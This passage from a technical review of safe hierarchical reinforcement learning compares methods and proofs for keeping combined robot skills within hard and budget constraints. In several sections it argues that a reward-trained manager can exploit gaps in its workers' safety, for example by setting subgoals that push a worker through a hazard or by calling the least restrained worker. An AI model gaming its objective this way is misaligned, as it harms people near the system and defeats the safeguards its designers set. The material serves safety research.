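$$N \le \frac{m\,(\delta_{\max} + B)}{K}$$

In the example with 20 segments, a possible gain of 10 points raises the bound from 0.1 to 2.1. A larger penalty still lowers the bound, but nearly optimal skills no longer guarantee a small bound.

### Results in six environments

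Lin and Brown tested the method on six simulated control problems. In Reach, a ball has to get to a target without entering any of six randomly placed hazard zones. In Run and Circle, a ball has to hold a target speed without crossing a boundary. In the other three, simulated bodies called Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah move in a given direction under a speed limit.

The users who supplied comparisons had only a few goals, such as the four corners in Reach or speeds of 0 and 5 in Run. The new tasks used other targets, so the manager had to combine skills. HalfCheetah is an exception because it can only go forwards or backwards, and the users had already covered both directions.

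Cost is scaled so that the agent trained on task reward alone scores 1.00. Safe-VPL had an average cost of 0.03 and Safe-CPL 0.02. Reward is scaled from 0 for random behaviour to 1.00 for a reference agent with access to the true safety signal, and the two variants scored 0.93 and 0.92. A single reward model for all users, weighted equally with the task reward, did worse on both measures, with a reward of 0.82 and a cost of 0.05. When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the averages for the two skill-based variants changed by only about 0.02.

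The raw counts are more informative for a hard constraint. The table gives average violations per run.

| Environment | Task reward only | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Run | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Circle | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant | 488.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Swimmer | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 696.3 | 2.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

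Reach has the weakest normalised results, with costs of 0.166 and 0.069 against 0.038 for the reference agent. This may be because the hazards move between episodes, so a skill cannot learn which part of the map is safe. But the task-only agent committed only 2.2 violations per run in Reach, which makes any remaining violation look large on the normalised scale. In HalfCheetah, the scale makes violations look small. Safe-CPL's cost of 0.018 represents about twelve violations per run, although a hard constraint allows none.

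These are still very large reductions for a manager that received no safety signal, and Lin and Brown achieved them with a weaker penalty than the proof requires. They used $K = 10$ because larger values hampered exploration. In Run, the user reward reaches 1 per step and a recording lasts 64 steps, so the proof requires a $K$ above 128. With $K = 10$, a user who wants speed 5 and judges by total reward would give 14 points to a recording at that speed with five forbidden steps, but only about 5 to a safe recording of a ball standing still. The comparisons can therefore favour unsafe behaviour, though both variants had 0.0 violations in Run.

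More worryingly, violations increased as Lin and Brown randomly flipped more of the users' choices, while task reward hardly changed. A developer who monitored only task reward would not notice the increase. The comparisons in all these experiments came from known reward functions, and Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people may agree less about what is safe.

### A small language task

Lin and Brown also tried the method on text. The prompt asks for a remark about a pet, and the agent chooses between two candidate answers. Each answer is about birds, dogs or cats, and some include harmful content. One simulated user supplies 80% of the comparisons and ranks birds first, then dogs, then cats. The other ranks them in the reverse order. Both reject harmful answers.

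The new tasks use rankings that neither user holds, such as B, A, C. The manager can still get every pair right by following the second user when comparing A and B, and the first user for any pair that includes C.

The agent trained on task reward alone scored 0.95 and picked a harmful answer 24% of the time. Lin and Brown's agent scored 0.75 and picked none. A score of 0.75 is about the best a harmless agent can get. Half of the test pairs contain one harmful answer, and in about half of those the harmful answer belongs to the higher-ranked category, so an agent that always refuses harmful answers loses about a quarter of the points. But each episode has only one choice, so this task shows that a manager can select among safe preferences and doesn't test what happens when skills follow one another.

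### Why the argument fails for budgets

Consider a run of two steps with a cost limit of 1. Skill A costs 1 at the first step and nothing at the second. Skill B costs nothing at the first step and 1 at the second. Each skill meets the limit when it controls the whole run. Lin and Brown point out that a manager that uses A and then B incurs a cost of 2:

| Manager's choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
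|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that switching can also lower a run's cost. Training a manager on task reward does not favor that order, and if the high-cost steps also earn high reward, the manager will learn the order in the third row.

The thirteen *fetch* calls broke the warehouse robot's limit of 60 units because the manager used a skill more often than the limit allowed. Here the run has a fixed length, and each skill meets the limit if it runs the whole time. But that total includes both the periods when the skill uses a lot and the periods when it uses little. The manager can run the skill during its heavy use and switch to another skill for the rest.

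Skills that are safe individually remain safe in combination under a hard constraint because it amounts to a budget of zero. When costs cannot be negative, segments with zero cost have a total cost of zero. If each segment instead has a positive limit $\xi$, the total cost of $m$ segments can reach $m\xi$.

Lin and Brown's remedy is to make the manager keep each skill for a fixed number of steps, $T'$. If $T'$ equals the length of the run, the manager chooses once and the skill's own total applies. But the manager can then no longer combine skills. In Reach, the users asked only for skills that go to corners. A manager that can switch may get to a target in the middle of the map by steering towards one corner and then another, but one that chooses once would have to find a single skill that goes straight there.

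Lin and Brown describe intermediate values of $T'$ as a trade-off between safety and task performance. That may be true on average, but the guarantee holds only at the extreme where the manager never switches skills. If A uses its whole allowance in the first half of a run and B uses its own in the second, a single switch at half-time still brings the total to twice the limit.

When users also disagree about how much cost is acceptable, Lin and Brown define the shared standard as the most permissive user's limit, because it is the only limit that every user's preferred behaviour stays within. Even a perfect guarantee would then allow costs that most users reject. If some forbidden pairs carry only small penalties, users agree only on avoiding the severe ones, and the skills inherit only that part of the standard.

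### Keeping the manager near familiar skills

The manager chooses $z'$ from a continuous space, so it can select skills that match no user in the training data. The worker will still produce actions for such a value, but it has not learned which of those actions are safe. If one of these values earns a high reward, training will lead the manager to choose it.

Lin and Brown limit this in two ways. They add a term $\beta_{\text{reg}} \log p(z')$ to the manager's objective, where $p$ is the prior, so a choice scores lower the less likely it is under the prior. They also pass the manager's output $x$ through a function that keeps it within a bound of 3.0:

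$$z' = \text{mean} + \text{standard deviation} \times 3.0 \tanh(x)$$

Each of the four numbers in $z'$ therefore stays within three standard deviations of its mean, a limit that excludes only about 1% of random draws from a normal distribution. All four numbers can still be extreme at once, which almost never happens in random draws, but the prior term discourages such combinations.

Lin and Brown varied the weight of the prior term from 0 to 10 to see how much it contributes. Higher weights made the agents safer but somewhat less effective. Lower weights made them mildly less safe, though still far safer than with task reward alone. Task reward changed little over a wide range of weights, which suggests the method doesn't need careful tuning. The comparison varied only the prior term, so it doesn't show what a manager would do without the bound.

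The idea of a bound appeared earlier in *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022), which trained a robot arm to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. *SAFER* found that learning skills from safe demonstrations alone can backfire, because generative models handle unfamiliar data poorly and a model that has never seen an unsafe action may rate one as likely. Its training objective therefore makes safe actions more likely and labelled unsafe actions less likely.

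Slack and colleagues also prove that some bound $\eta$ exists such that every latent choice between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ gives a safe action, whichever manager makes it. They assume that a safe action always exists and that the skill model has reached the optimum of its training objective. The proof doesn't determine how large $\eta$ is, and a tiny range would leave the manager almost nothing to choose from. They estimate $\eta$ from data. They start with a wide range, discard enough unsafe examples to bring their share down to a chosen level, shrink the range to fit what is left, and repeat until the range settles.

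The main tests allowed up to 15% unsafe actions. In 50,000 training steps on each of six new tasks, SAFER had fewer violations than PARROT, an earlier skill-learning method without the safety training. The gap was widest on the first task, with 610 violations against 6,332, and narrowest on the third, with 10 against 13. SAFER also succeeded more often on all six tasks, but on its worst task it had 1,707 violations, or about one every 29 steps.

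A bound of this kind does not fix the budget counterexample, because A and B can both be familiar skills. Judging each choice by the cost likely to follow it can help. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate future cost from a fixed dataset and build a latent space in which likely points correspond to low-cost actions. An upper policy is then optimized for reward within a bounded region of that space. Shrinking this region makes the policy more cautious.

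This policy kept its average total cost below the limit in all 28 benchmark tasks. Random choices from a high-probability region of the same space also did so in 27 of them, but went 28% over the limit in the other, a walking task, so the region is not safe for every way of choosing within it. Koirala and colleagues do prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed its limit:

$$\text{excess cost} \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\big)$$

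$C_m$ is the largest cost of a single step. The two $\varepsilon$ terms limit how far the safe policy may differ from the final policy and from the best possible one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is about $14{,}100\,C_m$, while the discounted cost of an entire run cannot exceed $100\,C_m$. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless the bracket is smaller than about 0.007, so the evidence that this policy respects its budget comes from the 28 tasks.

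## The view that the manager needs its own constraint

If a manager can exceed a budget by combining two individually safe skills, one remedy is to give the manager its own budget. Some researchers think every manager needs a constraint, whatever its workers have learned. They argue that a manager trained on reward alone will find any gap in its workers' safety, because exploiting these gaps often earns extra reward.

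### Accidents in which every part works

The principle behind this view comes from the study of engineering accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property". One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its landing legs during descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The onboard software treated these signals as proof of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the spacecraft crashed because its designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

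Conflicting goals can have the same effect. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their jobs reliably and still make an organization less safe if those jobs serve a goal other than safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the International Space Station. A manager trained on task reward is in a similar position, because the reward measures progress precisely but doesn't measure danger.

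*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual solution in robotics, which is to enforce constraints at several levels. The planner rules out forbidden goals and unsafe sequences of tasks, a motion planner enforces feasibility and resource limits, and the controller prevents collisions. This is meant to keep any level from breaking another level's guarantees without being detected.

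Leveson's principle is compatible with Lin and Brown's proof that safe skills compose under a hard constraint. The requirement for the lander's software covered leg signals but did not mention crashing, whereas Lin and Brown's skills have to avoid the same state-action pairs that count as harm for the whole run. If every skill always avoids those pairs, the manager cannot combine the skills into a harmful run. The case for constraining the manager is therefore strongest when workers treat safety as one consideration among several.

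### How a subgoal gets around a soft penalty

Many designers train a worker with a penalty for entering a hazard, which the worker weighs against its other aims. The worker can therefore still enter the hazard when doing so serves those aims enough to outweigh the penalty, and the manager chooses which of these tradeoffs the worker faces.

Suppose the warehouse robot's worker loses 1 point for each step and 10 points for entering a packing station. The manager has to get the robot to the other side of a row of stations, and it can set a subgoal to the north or to the south. Either subgoal is 4 steps away if the robot drives straight through the row. Driving around the row takes 10 steps to reach the north subgoal and 16 to reach the south one.

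| Subgoal | Worker's cost straight through | Worker's cost going around | Worker's route | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | Around | 10 |
| South | 4 + 10 = 14 | 16 | Through the station | 4 |

The worker applies the same penalties in both cases. But suppose the manager loses 1 point per step and nothing for hazards. The south subgoal takes 4 steps and the north one takes 10, so the manager will learn to set the south subgoal, even if that leaves the robot up to five steps further from its final destination. The manager only has to learn that some subgoals finish sooner than others, which requires no information about packing stations.

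In this example, the worker enters the hazard whenever the way around is more than 10 steps longer than the direct path. A penalty of 30 would prevent this crossing. If the worker's score covers an interval of $k$ steps, staying out of the hazard can lower that score by at most $k$ points, so any penalty above $k$ is larger than the loss from any detour. This is the same reasoning as Lin and Brown's condition on $K$, and it has the same weaknesses.

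The arithmetic shows that a manager could profit from such trades, which is not the same as catching one in the act. There is better evidence that a fixed price is hard to set well. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, trained a hierarchy to charge a simulated fleet of electric buses at a terminal with half as many chargers as buses. The manager assigns chargers, and the workers set the charging power. In one version, the reward includes a fixed penalty for running a battery too low, with a weight that the researchers tuned by search. The other version adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training, separately at each level:

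$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{measured cost} - \text{limit})\big)$$

This weight is a Lagrange multiplier. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it moves. With the fixed penalty, at least one battery ran too low on 8.9% of test days with six buses and 13.0% with twenty. With the adjustable weights, this happened on 0.8% and 1.1% of days, and the fleet also cost less to run. Qi and colleagues changed both levels at once, so their results favour adjustable weights over fixed ones but don't show which level needed the adjustment more.

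### Other ways past a worker's safety

A manager can also set subgoals unlike any the worker practised on. Lin and Brown address the latent-choice version of this problem by keeping the manager's choices near familiar skills. The evidence that unfamiliar subgoals cause harm is so far indirect. In *S3*, a simulated four-legged robot learned fastest when the manager set a subgoal every 10 steps, a distance the worker could handle, and learning became unstable at intervals of 50 steps or more. The method steers the manager towards subgoals with predictable outcomes, and as training went on, fewer of the worker's sampled end points fell in a hazardous part of the map. This fits the idea that subgoals beyond the worker's competence are dangerous, but the experiment did not compare familiar subgoals with unfamiliar ones.

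The manager may also set a subgoal that is safe in itself but that the worker cannot reach safely, such as a clear patch of floor behind an obstacle. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found that their manager could learn to set such subgoals even though they had trained it to prefer safe ones. The worker then had to find its own way around the obstacle, which is the kind of long-range problem the hierarchy was supposed to spare it.

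Finally, a manager with several workers could choose the least restrained one. If one version of *cruise* slows down for people and another hardly does, a manager rewarded for deliveries has a reason to call the faster one. Safe option-critic's objective for the manager would not discourage this, because the manager selects options by expected return alone. So far this is only an argument. To observe it, researchers could train two workers with different penalties for the same hazard, give both to a manager trained on reward, and record which one it uses near the hazard.

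### Safety terms at both levels

Gorbov and colleagues built their method, ITES, on an existing hierarchy in which the manager sets a subgoal every 10 or 20 steps. An extra training term keeps each subgoal close enough to reach in that time. They added a cost model $C_M$, a neural network that estimates the probability that a nearby state is safe.

Their first version of the manager scored each subgoal by its expected reward and by the cost model's verdict on the subgoal itself. Gorbov and colleagues found this insufficient because of the unreachable subgoals. They then added a cost critic, $Q_c$, which estimates the total cost from now until the end of the episode if the manager sets a given subgoal. The manager's training minimises

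$$L_{\text{manager}} = -Q(s,s_g,g) + \beta_1 L_{\text{near}}(s,s_g) - \beta_2\, C_M(s_g,s) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,s_g,g)$$

where $s_g$ is the subgoal and $g$ the final goal. $Q$ is the expected reward, $L_{\text{near}}$ penalises subgoals that are too far away, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight of the kind Qi and colleagues used.

In the packing-station example, the south subgoal lies on safe floor, so a check on the subgoal alone would pass it. But the critic also learns from the cost the worker incurs on the way there. Each time the worker cuts through a station to reach the south subgoal, the critic's cost estimate for that subgoal goes up, which makes the manager more likely to choose the north one.

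The worker has its own safety term because a robot can do harm on the way to a good subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard. During training, a second network, the world model, predicts where the worker's actions would lead. ITES picks one of the predicted states at random and raises the worker's score if the cost model rates that state as safe. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the cost over all the predicted states, but this made training less stable and the agent less safe.

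They tested ITES on two mazes for a four-legged robot and on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The maze robot incurs one unit of cost for each step it spends too close to a wall. The arm incurs cost while the object is in a hazardous area. The table compares ITES with the most successful non-hierarchical method on each task.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Next best success | Cost of next best |
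|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several other methods stayed within the limit in the C-shaped maze but never reached the goal. According to Gorbov and colleagues, these methods had low costs mainly because the robot stood still. The limit in the W-shaped maze is generous, since the robot may spend 200 steps in the danger zone during an episode of at most 500. ITES also earned the highest reward on three easier navigation tasks, with average costs between 22 and 33, below the limit of 40.

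Gorbov and colleagues say that ITES consistently met its budget across training runs, but the results from the C-shaped maze cast doubt on this. The mean cost there was 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run went over the limit of 25. Costs cannot be negative, and five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can have a standard deviation of at most about 13.7. ITES still satisfies the formal requirement, because a budget constraint limits the average cost.

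Only the cost critic's weight adjusts in response to the limit. Gorbov and colleagues chose fixed weights for the other two safety terms by trial, so those terms penalize unsafe behavior without enforcing a limit. This restricts what the worker's term can guarantee and matters for the comparisons in which the researchers removed one level's safety at a time.

### Removing the constraint from one level

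Gorbov and colleagues made that comparison in the C-shaped maze, with five training runs for each version. Constraining the manager alone substantially reduced the cost, but the cost still varied because the robot could break the rules while travelling to a safe subgoal. Adding safety at the worker's level reduced the cost further and made it more consistent. They report learning curves but no table of final values, so the size of each effect is hard to state.

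This is the most direct evidence that a constraint on the worker alone can be insufficient. However, the worker had a soft penalty based on an imperfect cost model and looked ahead only as far as the current subgoal. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a worker that never entered the danger zone. Gorbov and colleagues also didn't report whether the unconstrained manager had learned to set subgoals that made crossing worthwhile, so the extra cost may have a simpler explanation, such as subgoals inside the danger zone.

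Ascari and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, with a check on the manager and no safety training for the skills. Their agent moves around a simulated city using four options, each of which drives to the next junction in one direction. During school hours, pedestrians occupy the shortest route to the goal. The method estimates the probability that each option will finish safely and uses it to reweight the manager's choice:

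$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) \propto P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\;\Pi(o \mid s)$$

Here $\Pi(o \mid s)$ is the manager's original probability of choosing option $o$, and $\Pi^{+}$ is the probability after the check. If the manager gives 90% probability to an option that is 1% safe and 10% to one that is fully safe, the check cuts the dangerous option's probability to about 8%.

On the larger of two maps, this check reduced violations during training by 87% compared with a manager that had no cost term, and by 83% compared with one that had an adjustable penalty. The smaller map simulates inertia by making the agent repeat its previous move 30% of the time. There, violations were 80% lower than with the adjustable penalty, 79% lower than with a fixed penalty, and 75% lower than with a shield that checked single moves. The agent with the shield also had no options, so that last comparison changed two things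 at once. In all these comparisons, the agent learned its safety estimates during training. With estimates learned beforehand, violations almost disappeared on both maps.

Reweighting can fail to stop a manager that strongly prefers a dangerous option, a weakness these tests could not expose. If training raised the manager's preference for the dangerous option to 99.9%, the option would still have a probability of about 91% after the check. Only a safety estimate of zero blocks an option completely. In the simulated city, a violation ended the episode without a reward, so the manager had no incentive to develop such a preference. A harder test would reward the manager more for driving through the pedestrians.

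Two studies of multi-agent systems are more favourable to worker-level safety. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) put the safety mechanism in the low-level controller, and the system stayed safe throughout training, even early on, when its neural networks had learned little. After also running the safe controller without learned subgoals, the researchers concluded that high-level planning was important for coordinating the agents, beyond what the safety constraints required.

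*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) weakened the manager and the workers in turn. Success rates fell in every environment, both when the manager picked skills at random and when the workers' road-boundary constraints were switched off at random half the time. Switching off the constraints lowered success most where the agents' paths crossed. The experiment measured task success, so it shows that both levels contribute to performance but does not separate their contributions to safety.

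### Safe HIRO and its successors

*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, Safe HIRO, whose main protection is a safety layer that modifies the worker's actions. In simulation, the hierarchy kept more of its performance under safety constraints than a single-level policy did. Three members of the team continued this approach in *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023), which separates planning from control and handles the constraint only at the lower level.

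The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method of this type, apparently Safe HIRO, that also gives the manager a safety signal. The safety layer replaces risky actions, and the manager learns to choose subgoals that bring high reward with few replacements. This constrains the manager efficiently, because each replacement indicates that a subgoal was hard to pursue safely.

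Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with Safe HIRO on a task where a car must drive fast between two boundaries. ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO 216. On the benchmark's safety measure, where lower is better, ITES scored −229 and Safe HIRO −480. Safe HIRO was therefore slower but kept a larger margin, helped by information about the distance to the boundaries that ITES didn't use. Safe HIRO also needs a smooth cost function to train its safety layer, so it could not run on the version of the task with a simple safe-or-unsafe signal. ITES ran on that version and never entered the danger zone.

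### The case for leaving the manager alone

People who prefer to build safety into the skills object that constraining the manager requires new safety data for each task. ITES, for example, first takes 30,000 random steps in the environment to train its two predictive models, after which the cost model recognises only 20–30% of the hazardous states. In the C-shaped maze, it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. For the warehouse robot, those steps would include more of the near misses that the team wanted to prevent.

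Some of this data could be reused. A model of which places are dangerous should remain useful when the robot gets a new task in the same building. The cost critic is harder to reuse because it predicts what this manager and this worker will do on the way to a particular goal. Ascari and colleagues instead estimate the safety of one option at a time. That estimate does not depend on the manager's policy, so a team can learn it once, from data collected under any manager, and reuse it. However, it does not cover what happens after the option ends. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) presents a method that allows limits to change without retraining, which helps when two warehouses tolerate different amounts of risk.

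The defenders also reply that no reward can induce a worker to do something it always refuses to do. If the robot's worker will not enter a packing station for any reward, it takes 16 steps to reach the south subgoal and 10 to reach the north one. A manager rewarded for speed then learns to choose north. It needs no cost signal, because the worker's refusal makes the south subgoal slower to reach, and the manager's reward already accounts for delays.

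*FAITH* (2026) offers some support for this reply. The researchers trained a policy to maximise reward while a fixed safety filter, a program, checked each action it proposed and overrode unsafe ones. The policy scored 99.98% for safety in one environment and 100% in the other. It was a single policy rather than a manager with workers, but it had the same incentive to find gaps in the filter and evidently found very few.

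I find no similar escape for budgets.

In Lin and Brown's counterexample, neither skill ever takes a forbidden step, so a worker has nothing to refuse. Only something that tracks the total cost can stop the manager from combining the two expensive halves.

### What refusal costs

A worker that refuses may also fail to finish the job. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how often this happens. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. A filter checks each planned action of five pushes and brakes the ball if it judges the action unsafe. Mootz and colleagues set every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions and left the planner unchanged.

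The filters differed in the information they used. One used the planner's compressed representation of the camera images, and another used a version of that representation also trained with safety labels. A third had a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels. For reference, the researchers also tested a filter that received the block's exact position from the simulator. The table covers the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable. The share that ended in a collision is 100% minus the shares for the other two outcomes.

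| Filter | Reached the goal | Stalled | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Planner's representation | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Representation trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The planner's representation no longer contained the block's position, so a filter that used it could not distinguish a safe push from the same push towards the block. It had to reject both to keep its rate of missed hazards low. On recorded data, it rejected 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter with the separate encoder. With the latter filter, the ball reached the goal as often as with no filter, and stalls replaced most of the collisions.

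Training the manager with the filter in place should reduce stalling, since a manager that loses reward when its worker stops can learn to propose something else. The planner in this test had no chance to learn this. In *FAITH*, the policy earned less reward when it could not adapt to the filter during training. But a manager that adapts also changes the mix of actions the filter checks. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend the 2% bound to the actions a planner proposes.

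A filter can also avoid stalls if it has alternatives. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) tested one that selects among several planned trajectories when a wall blocks the way. It reached a goal in 98 of 100 scenarios with a short planning horizon and in 99 with a longer one, without a collision in either case. A worker that receives a single subgoal has fewer options and often can only stop.

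Stopping is safe only if the worker refuses early enough. Mootz and colleagues' filter counts an action as unsafe if the ball would hit something while braking afterwards. A filter that checked only the next movement would refuse too late.

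## The view that skills must be built to be joined

Sometimes a worker cannot refuse in time because of the state the previous skill left the robot in. Engineers in control theory, the field that designs controllers for machines such as aircraft and robots, have long studied what happens when one controller takes over from another. From their point of view, every skill should be required to end, or preferably stay throughout, in states that the other skills can handle, rather than just to be safe alone. A skill that is safe alone can finish without harm and still leave the robot in a state from which harm is certain. If all the skills meet the stricter requirement, a manager can combine them without a cost signal of its own.

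### A crash that starts at the hand-off

Suppose the warehouse robot's *cruise* skill ends at a junction with the robot moving at 2 metres per second, 1 metre from a shelf. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 2 metres, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from the moment *cruise* ends, it hits the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second.

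*Cruise* is safe alone because it kept to its speed limit, touched nothing and ended before the impact. Engineers trained *turn* from speeds of at most 1 metre per second, where the robot needs half a metre to stop, and *turn* is safe from every state in that start set. Yet no safe continuation exists at this hand-off, because the robot hits the shelf under every possible sequence of motor commands. Lin and Brown's proof assumes that a safe continuation always exists, but *cruise* ended in a state that has none. If options may start anywhere, as in safe option-critic, the manager can even call *turn* at full speed.

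The fix is for *cruise* to start braking 1.5 metres before the junction, so that it arrives at 1 metre per second. This takes only a quarter of a second longer. But a team that tests *cruise* by itself has no reason to ask for this change, since the faster version passes every test.

### One safe set for every skill

A set $K$ of states is a common safe set if every skill, started from any state in $K$, takes only permitted actions and keeps the system inside $K$ at every step until it stops. If a run starts in such a set, any switching between skills is safe.

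The first skill keeps the state in $K$ at every step, including its last. The second skill therefore starts in $K$ and keeps the state there, as does every later skill. The run never leaves $K$, so it never contains a forbidden state-action pair. The manager can pick the skills in any order, or interrupt one halfway, because the state is always in $K$. This proof therefore also covers managers that set subgoals.

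For the warehouse robot, a natural choice of $K$ is the set of states in which it can still stop:

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Full braking from the edge of this set keeps the robot inside it, because each metre of travel reduces $d$ by 1 metre and $v^2$ by $2a$. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from the shelf, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so *Cruise* has left $K$ and fails the test.

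Each skill needs one check, so three skills need three checks, however many sequences a manager can form from them. The proof also allows for a little randomness. If each motor command has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking the robot out of $K$, the chance that it leaves $K$ during an errand of 6,000 commands is at most 0.6%.

Separate safe sets do not give this result. Suppose *cruise* keeps the robot in a set that allows speeds up to 2 metres per second, and *turn* keeps it in one that allows only 1. If the manager switches from *cruise* to *turn* at 2 metres per second, the robot is outside the set in which *turn* is safe. Letting the manager make its first choice only in states that belong to both sets would not help, because *cruise* can then accelerate the robot out of the overlap.

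People who favour the "safe alone" criterion could reasonably reply that every state from which a crash is unavoidable can be added to the list of forbidden states. *Cruise* would then break a rule when it arrived too fast, and Lin and Brown's argument would hold if every skill were safe from every state not on the longer list. But a designer writing that list would have to work out where the robot can still stop, which is the same work as finding $K$.

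### Two stable controllers that fail together

Control theorists met a version of this problem in switched systems, where the rule that moves the state changes from time to time. Suppose two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, measure how far the robot is off course, and skills A and B each multiply them by a matrix at every step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

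Either skill, repeated, brings both numbers to zero. Alternating them does the opposite.

| Step | A every time | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 4 | (1, 0.06) | (4.5, 19.1) |
| 10 | (0.04, 0.001) | (406, 1,721) |

Skill A halves both numbers but also adds twice the second to the first. When A runs alone, the second number shrinks toward zero, so A soon adds almost nothing to the first. Skill B adds to the second number from the first, so when the manager alternates the two skills, each error increases the other. In the long run, the errors grow every two steps by a factor of about 4.49, the largest eigenvalue of the product $AB$. If a deviation above 100 means hitting a shelf, alternating the skills causes a collision on the seventh step, although neither skill alone produces a deviation above 2 from this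 start.

Peet's *Lecture 20* lists this as one of two non-intuitive facts about switching. The other is that clever switching between two unstable controllers can produce a stable system. A hierarchy can therefore also behave better than its parts, as it did in Jain and colleagues' grid.

One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a measure $V(x)$ of distance from the target that every skill reduces at every step. The states with $V(x)$ below some level then form a set that no skill can take the state out of, and if that set contains nothing forbidden, it is a common safe set. A and B have no such function, since alternating them makes the state grow. If each 2 in the matrices were 0.5, the ordinary length of the vector $x$ would work as one, because either skill would shorten $x$ by at least 19% at every step.

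In *Stability of switched systems*, Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse give a condition under which a family of stable linear systems always has a common Lyapunov function. The condition concerns the Lie algebra that the systems' matrices generate, which reflects how much the order of multiplication matters. In the simplest case, order makes no difference. Any mixed sequence of A and B steps then has the same effect as all the A steps followed by all the B steps, and both parts shrink the state.

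Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which requires the manager to keep each skill for a set time before switching. In the example, if each skill runs for four steps at a time, the state still grows by 0.8% every eight steps. With a minimum of five, every turn by either skill cuts the length of $x$ to at most 63% of what it was. *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) credits Morse with formulating dwell time in 1996. A later version limits only the average rate of switching, so the manager can occasionally switch several times in quick succession.

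Dwell time works better here than Lin and Brown's fixed holding period did for budgets, because a temporary error fades if the manager waits, whereas a cost still counts against the budget. But waiting is also risky. A manager that must hold *cruise* for five more steps cannot switch when someone steps into the aisle, so *cruise* has to deal with that person itself.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced a more flexible tool that gives each skill its own Lyapunov function. Roughly, whenever the manager returns to a skill, that skill's function must have a lower value than it did the last time the skill took over. This suits skills that have no common Lyapunov function, but it again constrains the manager, because someone has to check the values at each hand-off.

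### Ending where the next skill can start

In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) found a way to join skills with different safe sets. Their robot arm had to use a flat paddle to bat a thrown ping-pong ball along its workspace, knock it over a thin beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot.

They pictured each controller as a funnel. The mouth is the controller's domain $D$, the set of ball states from which it can bring the ball to its goal $G$, and the spout is the goal. One controller prepares another if its goal lies inside the other's domain:

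$$G(\text{first}) \subset D(\text{second})$$

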